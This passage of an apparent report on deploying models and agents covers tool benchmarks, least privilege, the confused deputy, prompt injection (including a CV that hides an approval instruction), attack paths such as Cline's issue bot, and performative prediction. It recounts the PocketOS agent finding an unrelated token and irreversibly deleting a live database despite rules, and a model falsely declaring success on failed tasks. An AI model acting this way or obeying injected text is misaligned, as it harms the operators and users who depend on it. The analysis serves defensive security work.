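The tools in Jia and colleagues' test suited the tasks unusually well. The researchers had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and turned 72 working solutions into candidate tools. Reviewers later removed the tools that fitted only one task. Even so, a firm that connects its existing software to a model can't expect such a good match.

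Hu and colleagues blame the losses on confusion between using tools and clicking the mouse. With the tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took fewer steps, 19.1 on average instead of 23.3, but finished fewer tasks. A model they trained specifically to choose between the two methods did benefit from the tools, and its score rose from 42.9% to 46.8%.

Fan and colleagues found that the non-reasoning version ignored useful tools, invented tool names and more often declared success on tasks it had failed. The reasoning version largely avoided inventing tools, but it used one in only 55 of 309 tasks, although tools could have helped in 230. It never called a tool in the video player VLC, yet its score there rose from 24.7% to 40.0% when tools were available. The researchers attributed such changes to the altered prompt and random variation, so part of each overall difference did not come from using tools.

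Giving a model more tools can make it perform worse. Jia and colleagues normally showed a model only the tools for the application it had open. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its score on a shorter, 15-step version of the test fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test based on personal applications, also found that models performed better with fewer candidate tools. The way a model accesses its tools also affects performance. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B with the same abilities available through either MCP or a command line. On simulated household tasks, the model scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line, but it did slightly better with MCP on simulated shopping.

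The OSWorld comparisons all measure what narrow tools add to an agent that already has a general one, a mouse and keyboard. Often the narrow tools mainly give the agent a quicker way to do something it could already do. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared narrow tools with a browser more directly, using 175 office tasks and six models. Agents given exactly the right tools for each task scored 13.79 points higher on average than agents with a browser. When agents had to find the tools among more than 18,000, the advantage fell to 5.39 points, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with the browser. A firm that confines a bot to a few well-chosen tools won't necessarily get worse work.

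Calling tools correctly is also becoming less of an obstacle. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) examined about 6,900 failures by 20 models and classed only 36.7% as problems with tools. The rest were cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding the task or drawing the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned.

Accuracy is a limited measure of the powers that tools give an agent. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with images and text often did nearly as well with their tools disabled, so a correct answer from an agent with tools doesn't prove that it needed them. But a model without tools can't send an email or change a record. It can only describe the action. In Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' Azure tests, GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. A test that records only whether the agent completed its task would score that deletion the same as leaving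 the task unfinished.

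## Access rights, credentials and untrusted input

GPT-5 could delete a virtual machine in the Azure tests only because the software around it had permission to do so. A model can request only the actions its tools offer, and those requests succeed only if the software's access rights allow them.

### Accounts, tokens and scopes

People usually log in under their own names, but a program that runs unattended usually has a service account, which belongs to the software and has its own permissions. In the bank example, the program that freezes accounts might have a service account that can change a customer's status but not their balance.

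The program shows which account it is using by sending a credential with each request, often a long string of characters called a token. With many tokens, the service checks that the token is valid but not who is using it, so a thief or another program can use it as well as its owner can. A token's scope is what it permits, which can be limited by operation (reading but not deleting), data (one project but not another) or time (an hour but not a year).

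The usual rule for setting scopes is the principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the privileges that their job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes accidental misuse of their privileges less likely.

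Developers often break the rule, probably because a scope that is too narrow is much easier to notice than one that is too broad. A program whose token permits too little fails within minutes and someone fixes it, but excess permissions can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission that it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, let users name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own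 permission to overwrite the file.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's words it "became wrong" when staff added the permission. The bank in the earlier example changes its classifier's effect in much the same way when it connects the flags to a freeze.

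Hardy's remedy is a kind of ticket that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. (Security engineers call this a capability, but Sharkey and colleagues' paper uses that word in a different sense.) A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a ticket for one of their own files. They can't hand over a ticket for the billing file because they don't have one. The remedy depends on the compiler keeping the user's ticket separate from its own, which is easy for ordinary code.

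### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a model's input, written by an outsider, that the model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. For example, if a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, a candidate might hide a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

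In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks gives developers false confidence. Database software handles commands and data differently, so developers can pass it a user's text in a form that will never run as a command. A language model receives a recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but neither method enforces the separation. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because it has no reliable way to separate one author's text from another's, as Hardy's compiler could with its two tickets.

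In prompt injection, a third party turns a model against the person or company using it, whereas in jailbreaking, users get a model to break its developer's rules for their own purposes. A fraud classifier, which can only return a score, isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, though a criminal can still disguise a payment so that it scores low.

### Permissions as a graph

A component's settings list what it can access directly, which Saltzer and Schroeder call its domain. It can usually affect more than that, because the things it can change affect other things. A graph can show these indirect effects. Its points are programs, accounts, data stores, credentials and the people who supply input. An arrow runs from A to B if anyone who controls A can use it to change B or to act with B's permissions.

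Some arrows represent ordinary write access. Others exist because B loads files that A can change in shared storage, or because A can read a credential for B. Read-only access therefore isn't always harmless, since reading one file that contains a password may be enough to change a whole database.

A review of a system's settings shows at most what the system can affect directly, but it can also affect other things through a chain of connections. Suppose a software project has 12 automated jobs that share a store of files, and only one has permission to publish releases. If that job loads files from the shared store, the other 11 can all affect what it publishes.

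One new connection can give many components a way to affect others. If 40 components can affect A (including A itself) and B can affect 25 (including B itself), a connection that lets A affect B creates up to 40 × 25 = 1,000 new pairs in which one component can affect another.

The graph shows what is possible but not how likely it is. In a large company, administrators' accounts connect almost everything to everything else, so the graph is most useful for narrower questions, such as whether any path leads from text a stranger can write to something whose loss would be damaging.

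### Cline's issue-triage bot

Cline makes an open-source coding assistant and keeps its code on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, it set up a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. It could also run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

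The commands ran on a temporary machine, so they might have done little lasting harm on their own. But automated jobs in a GitHub repository share a cache of files, which saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from that cache and had the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

| From | To | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | The bot | The bot reads the issues they write |
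| The bot | The shared cache | The bot's commands can alter stored files |
| The shared cache | The nightly release job | The job loads and runs those files |
| The nightly release job | Publishing tokens | The job needs them to publish |
| Publishing tokens | Users' computers | Users install what Cline publishes |

Someone checking the bot's repository permissions would have found nothing about releases. The cache was also easy to overlook, because any job can use it even if the job's settings don't mention it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism applies here too, under which designers should share as little as possible between users because anything shared can become a path between them.

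The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he lists three further attempts to reach the company, which brought only a ticket number. He also found that the tokens for the nightly test versions could publish the main versions, so keeping separate tokens gave no protection. He made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

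The replacement failed for npm, the registry from which users install Cline's command-line program. Staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, someone anonymously told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

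At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, about eight hours later, and revoked the token. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. According to an excerpt in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the program had around 90,000 downloads a week, which would be about 4,300 in eight hours at an even rate.

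The route through the bot is the most likely explanation, but nobody has proved it. Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of the repository. He saw suspicious failures in Cline's release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with an attack through the cache, but he couldn't tell where the attack had started.

In October 2026, attackers exploited an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Their choice of what to install, rather than any safeguard, spared users serious harm. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), they later published a package that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

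Cline has since abandoned the AI triage bot, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that issues credentials for each release. Either of the first two changes would have blocked the attack path if made in December. The third would not have kept an intruder out of the release job, but it would have made a stolen token useless by 17 February.

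### Salesloft Drift

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, so that visitors to its website could contact it. Drift was connected to Salesforce, where Cloudflare kept its customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets a company authorise one application to use another on its behalf. The authorised application then holds a token that gives it access to the other.

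The attackers stole the Drift chatbot's tokens, so they did not need to trick the chatbot. According to a Salesloft statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then into Drift's cloud systems, where they found the tokens for its customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from numerous companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's statement did not explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud systems.

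At Cloudflare, the final export took just over three minutes and contained the text of support cases. Customers sometimes paste keys or logs into these cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Larsen and colleagues believe that such credentials were the attackers' main target. Each pasted token linked the support records to a customer's own systems, although no administrator had set up that link.

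A narrower scope might have reduced the damage. A contact chatbot may need to create a support case, but it probably does not need to export all of them. Even with narrower scopes, though, one supplier would still have held working tokens for hundreds of companies. In June 2026, the market intelligence company Klue confirmed a similar breach, in which an intruder used its integrations to reach customers' data in Salesforce and other services (Millward, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, 2026).

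### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. No attacker was involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

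The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it came across a mismatched credential. It looked for another, found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could delete anything.

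Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault this was. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted and each has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope available, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted limits on what they can do. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database, but one confined to the live project, for managing its domains, might still have been able to delete the volume.

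Their accounts of the backups also differ, partly because Crane wrote before the recovery. At that point, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway did have separate disaster backups and later recovered the database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion, but wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic.

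The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the developer gave the model access to the live system, but in Crane's account the agent found that access itself. Without the token, deleting the live database would have been an absolute capability of the agent but not a reachable one. Leaving the token in a file the agent could read made the deletion reachable, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

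PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and he and much of the press called the list a confession. Because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question, the list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, but better evidence that the rules were in the model's input and did not prevent the deletion.

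A delay before deletion would have worked better than a rule. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), Railway staff explained this to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Since the PocketOS incident, the delay has applied to both routes, whether the request comes from a person, a script or a model.

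### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, all at the same time. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it.

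An AI system can easily end up with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant that can read and send email has all three, since anyone can write to it. The outward channel is often hard to spot, because even a request to load an image can carry stolen data in the image's address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the problem, and says that the vendors usually fixed it by closing that channel. But users who connect their own tools through MCP may create the combination without any vendor knowing. GitHub's own MCP server provided all three by itself, since it could read public issues, access private repositories and publish changes.

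Willison is sceptical of claims that a filter can catch a high share of attacks, such as 95%. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 60. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. David C therefore recommends that companies monitor failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

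The three conditions concern data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet them can still be dangerous. The PocketOS agent deleted a database, which required neither text from an outsider nor a way to send stolen data out. A reviewer can also miss risks by applying the conditions only to a bot's own tools. Cline's bot worked on a public repository, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key used to bill its use of Claude. A reviewer would notice the risk to the publishing tokens only by tracing the path through the cache.

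David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Cline's bot couldn't have run commands, because strangers can't run commands on Cline's machines. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the bot from labeling issues, since GitHub doesn't let strangers do that in someone else's repository. A workable compromise is to have the model choose from a fixed list of labels and let ordinary code apply the choice. A successful injection could then cause only a wrong label, which makes the effects of a general model almost as narrow as a classifier's.

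### Ordinary access-control failures

Some engineers would say that the underlying problem in these cases isn't AI. The Salesloft Drift incident fits that view completely, because a plain contact form with the same token would have exposed the same records. SecurityWeek reported that Salesloft maintained that no weakness in Drift was responsible. After the PocketOS deletion, someone replying to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Railway's system treated the agent's request as it would have treated a script's. Even at Cline, the unauthorised release depended on staff deleting the wrong token, and the company acknowledges that none of the techniques was new.

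Narrow scopes, short-lived credentials and delayed deletion limit the damage from careless employees and thieves as well as models, because a token gives the same access to whoever holds it.

The argument is weaker on how likely the damage is. A script for updating a test system would have stopped with an error when it hit the same credential problem, rather than searching other files for a token. An excessive permission can sit unused in an ordinary program for years, until someone changes the code or breaks in, but a general model may find and use it during routine work. A human developer might do the same, and people have also deleted live databases by mistake. But Abdelwahab argues that people usually know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help when it goes wrong, while agents tend to carry on.

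At Cline, the language model also gave strangers a new way to attack. Normally they would have had to get malicious code past a reviewer or take over a maintainer's account, but with the bot they only had to write an issue. Cline now compares this to giving every GitHub user access to its command line. Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, but if David C is right, they can't fully repair a language model, so its permissions have to allow for the times when someone fools it. Willison (2026) endorses similar advice for unattended coding agents, which is to isolate them from the rest of the computer and keep cloud credentials out of their reach.

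These incidents are known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often agents misuse a permission or how many bots like Cline's run without trouble. The engineers' argument is almost entirely correct for a narrow model such as a fraud classifier, because the access rights that matter belong to the programs that act on its score.

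## Outputs reused by other systems

A score can also reach programs that the classifier's owner doesn't know about. Suppose the example bank logs every fraud score so that engineers can check the classifier's performance. A year later, the lending team finds the log and starts using it to screen loan applicants. The classifier's scores now affect who gets a loan, even though the fraud team has changed nothing.

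### Undeclared consumers and correction cascades

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), would call the lending team's program an undeclared consumer, because it uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing. They adapted the idea from an older software problem called visibility debt. They say undeclared consumers appear because engineers on a deadline use whatever signal is most convenient, and nothing stops them if the output has no access controls.

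When a lending team reuses a fraud team's score, it relies on a score that nobody tested on loans, and the fraud team can disrupt lending without realising it by changing the score. Even an improvement can cause problems. If the score has always been too high, the systems that use it have probably adjusted to the error, so correcting it without warning disrupts them.

Such an adjustment can itself be a model. Suppose the fraud classifier gives some business payments a score of 0.30 when only 20% of them are fraudulent. The business team adds a small model that subtracts 0.10. Later, the fraud team corrects the original score to 0.20, and the business team's model lowers it to 0.10, half the true rate. Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such models a correction cascade. It can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original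 model the inputs it needs to distinguish these payments from others, or building a separate model for them. For undeclared consumers, they recommend access restrictions, so that the lending team has to ask first.

The paper sums up the wider problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a single model, a change to one input can alter the weight of all the others. The paper draws on experience at one company and reports no measurements, but later work has found similar effects in chains of models. *QUIVER* (2026) examined a system in which one component rewords text before a search. When the researchers deliberately varied the rewording, the later steps took a different path in 37.5% of comparisons, up from 12.9% in ordinary use. The rewordings would have passed tests of that component alone.

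A system built on another company's model can also change when its developers have done nothing. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described model providers' updates that improved or broke their software agents overnight. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that the affected company may be unable to undo such a change without switching suppliers.

### The reliability of a chain

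If five steps each work 98% of the time and fail independently, all five succeed with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Ten such steps all succeed about 82% of the time, and twenty about 67%. For a five-step chain to reach 98%, each step must be about 99.6% reliable.

Failures are independent if one step's failure doesn't change the probability that the others fail. Steps that share training data or a base model may instead fail on the same inputs, which makes a chain more reliable when every step has to succeed. If each of five steps fails on 2% of inputs, the chain works 98% of the time when they all fail on the same inputs, 90.4% when their failures are independent, and 90% when their failures never overlap. The independent estimate is therefore close to the worst case.

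When one step checks another, shared failures let more errors through. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a checker catches 90% of the errors, leaving 0.2% of outputs wrong. A second, equally good checker that fails independently would reduce this to 0.02%. If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 0.2%, ten times the rate expected by an owner who assumes the checkers are independent.

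Language models do share many of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. (A vote can also lose to its best member simply because the other members are weak, so the 87% is the better evidence.)

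The evidence is mixed on whether a shared base model causes models to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap in errors between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no distinguishable difference between models of the same family and others. Unrelated models may agree on wrong answers because of similar training text or the questions themselves. Buying the checker from a different supplier may therefore help less than it seems to.

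### Errors passed between language models

The multiplication also assumes that each step receives the kind of input it was tested on. A step that works correctly can still pass on a wrong answer if it receives a wrong figure.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied reused outputs in a chain of four language-model agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer turned them into prose and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the paper's example, the analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from a false cost figure for Boeing, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the paragraph.

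Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures after the first step. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of them at that point but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of that fall may be harmless, because some of the errors may have dropped out before the final report. About 39% of the planted errors did so in a later run that used a different model and had no checks.

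In that later run, 60.7% of the errors survived without checks, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the checking method. The comparison is biased towards early checks, though, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them.

Their data also show that extra checks can add little when they miss the same errors. The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have caught 89.4%. They caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first check alone, which is unsurprising since all three used the same matching code. Multiplying the miss rates predicted that 10.6% of errors would survive, well below the measured 16.2%.

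Other studies also found that later agents rarely repair early mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest predictor of failure. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, including some with a designated reviewer, every agent eventually adopted the error. However, the researchers put it in the first agent's standing instructions, which probably gave it more authority than an ordinary mistake would have.

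### A fraud flag on an industry list

Suppose the example bank holds any payment that scores above 0.024, the threshold that suits a $5 hold. It also adds each flagged customer to a list it shares with other banks, which refuse to open accounts for anyone on it. A customer whose payment scores 0.31 then faces a short hold at the first bank and can't open an account at the other banks.

| What the first bank knows | What the list contains |
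|---|---|
| The score was 0.31, so the payment was probably legitimate | "Suspected fraud: yes" |
| The threshold was 0.024, because a hold is cheap | Nothing |
| Only about 15% of flags are correct | Nothing |
| The flag concerned one payment | The customer's name |
| The score came from a model that the bank has since replaced | Nothing |
| An analyst cleared the payment the next day | The original entry, unless someone removes it |

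The yes/no field reflects the first bank's view of costs but doesn't include the reasons for it. If refusing an honest customer does as much harm as the $300 freeze in the earlier example, the other banks should refuse a customer only when the probability of fraud is above 60%. They can't apply that rule because the list doesn't include the probability. The first bank could be adding up to 4,995 honest customers to the list each day.

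A copied flag can also be mistaken for independent evidence. The example classifier flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 180. If the odds start at 1 to 999, one flag raises the probability of fraud to about 15%. Assuming that a customer's payments are either all fraudulent or all legitimate, an independent flag on the same customer from a second bank with an equally good classifier raises the odds to about 32 to 1, or 97%. If the second bank copied the first bank's flag, the probability is still 15%. A third bank that sees only the two flags can't tell whether the second was independent or copied.

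Sculley and colleagues treat a bare number in a machine-learning system as a warning sign, and argue that a prediction should carry information about the model that made it and how to use it. A list entry could include the score, the model's version, the original source and an expiry date. The other banks don't have to read these details, but without them even a careful bank can't judge how far to rely on a flag. The flags may also return to the first bank as training data. The EU's highest court has ruled on a similar reuse of credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA.

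### Detection of child abuse images

Technology companies that look for child sexual abuse images often compare a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a list of hashes of known images. In the US, companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police.

*Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes what can happen when such a list is used without its qualifications. William Lawshe stored legal adult pornography on Verizon's cloud service. According to his complaint, one image matched a hash that NCMEC had tagged as only "unconfirmed". Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, reported the image the same day without anyone looking at it, yet the report stated that the company had viewed the whole image and that it showed a child. Police arrested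 Lawshe. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage, and *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the case can go ahead.

A list can record where its judgements came from. Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, describes how a Google employee's decision about one user's file becomes a list entry that can trigger reports about other users years later. In that case, Google reported that it had identified one file by its hash, so the police officer knew that a person had once judged an identical image but nobody had reviewed this copy. She checked it herself before others sought search warrants.

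Two better-known cases involved images that were on no list. Since 2018, Google has had an AI tool that recognises abuse images nobody has catalogued. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem, and a nurse then asked the family to send pictures for a doctor to review. His phone backed the photos up to Google, and the tool flagged them. According to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a Google moderator would have reviewed the photos before the company locked his account and reported him to NCMEC. The next day, the same thing happened to a father in Houston who had taken photos for a paediatrician.

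The San Francisco father, whom the newspaper calls Mark, lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. His phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies. The flag therefore locked him out of accounts that no engineer had connected to an image classifier. It also hampered the investigation, because his phone number and email address didn't work when the detective tried to reach him.

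Google's systems had passed the accusations on quickly. The police cleared both men, but Google restored neither account, even after Mark sent it the police report. NCMEC's 2021 count of more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" also included both sons.

Google stood by its decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, and a later search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment.

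Nobody outside Google knows how many such errors there are. EFF, a digital rights organisation that criticised the company's handling of both cases, suggests there could be hundreds or thousands. It also cites LinkedIn's review of 75 accounts reported to EU authorities in late 2021 after matches with known images. Only 31 of the accounts involved confirmed abuse material. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent every wrongful lockout. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* covers a developer whom Google locked out for months after he uploaded a widely used AI dataset without knowing that it contained abuse images.

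### Mass reporting on TikTok

Hoffmann writes that TikTok sometimes removes videos automatically once enough users have reported them as breaking the rules, and that trolls have used this against creators from minority groups. Penalties grow as reports accumulate, up to deletion of the account.

The evidence for automatic removal is weak. Hoffmann cites the AI Incident Database's *Incident 133*, which calls the abuse alleged and rests on a single first-person account, Montoya's *TikTok Deleted My Account Because I'm a Latina Trans Woman* (2020). Montoya introduces the claim about automatic removal with "From what I've gathered". She is a stronger source on the penalties, which she experienced herself. She won most of her appeals, but her livestreaming bans grew longer and TikTok eventually deleted her account, which had more than 300,000 followers.

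TikTok told the Los Angeles Times that mass reporting neither triggers automatic removal nor makes removal more likely (*‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’*, 2021). One developer of mass-reporting software said that his program worked only on videos that broke the rules, but another said that his had removed innocent videos until TikTok fixed a bug. In *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, Sugebo (2026) reported similar complaints from Ethiopia that people were selling account takedowns, but added that these claims needed verification.

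TikTok (2026) replied that it acts only on violations, and that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. That figure is a poor measure of wrongful removals because it depends partly on how many people appeal. A worldwide average could also hide a high error rate among creators targeted by trolls.

However TikTok's software works, counting reports has the same weakness as counting flags on the banks' list. A hundred reports sent by one person's script provide almost no evidence about a video, unlike reports from a hundred viewers who each object to it.

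The growing penalties are better established. In *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system*, de Bailliencourt (2023) announced that each violation would add a strike to an account and enough strikes would bring a permanent ban. Strikes expire after 90 days, and a successful appeal removes them. Montoya had complained that under the earlier system, a flag stayed on the account even after TikTok found the video acceptable. Removing a strike can't restore lost viewers, however. One gaming creator told the Los Angeles Times that he won most of his appeals, but only after his videos had been down for 48 to 72 hours, by which time the trend might have passed.

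## Feedback loops between predictions and data

A model that triggers actions also changes the records that engineers later use to test and retrain it. If a bank blocks every payment that its classifier flags, it never learns which of those payments were legitimate. If police patrol where a program sends them, they find crime there and miss it elsewhere. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data would look the same whichever model was used, but this assumption can fail as soon as the model is connected to an action.

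### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) formalizes this problem mathematically. It defines performative predictions as those that influence the outcomes they forecast. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Instead of one fixed distribution of data, each model has its own, D(θ), which describes the cases that arise when that model is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

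PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would produce itself.

An example adapted from the paper's biased coin shows the difference. Half of a bank's loan applicants belong to a riskier group and half to a safer one. At a standard interest rate, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group default. The model predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the riskier group and 50% − θ for the safer one, and the bank sets interest rates accordingly. These interest rates raise the riskier group's default rate to 60% + θ/4 and lower the safer group's to 40% − θ/4.

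| Model | Prediction for the riskier group | Their actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the old data | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Second, after one retraining | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it is wrong about both groups. It exaggerates the difference between them, which leads the bank to set prices that widen the real difference and make each applicant's outcome easier to predict. The model is optimal only in that it minimizes the bank's error, and the riskier group does worse under it than under any other model in the table.

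Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount, so the best parameters don't jump when the data change slightly. It must also be β-smooth, which limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly they determine the best parameters. In the loan example, ε is 1/4 and γ and β are both 2, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

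When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it predicts a clear road, drivers fill it. An app that retrains each night on that day's traffic will alternate between the two predictions and be wrong every day. One of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples has the same structure, and no stable model exists for it.

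When a model stops changing from one retraining to the next, this convergence is little evidence that it is the best model available. Stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity is small enough, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that in general neither property implies the other.

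### Patrols and police records

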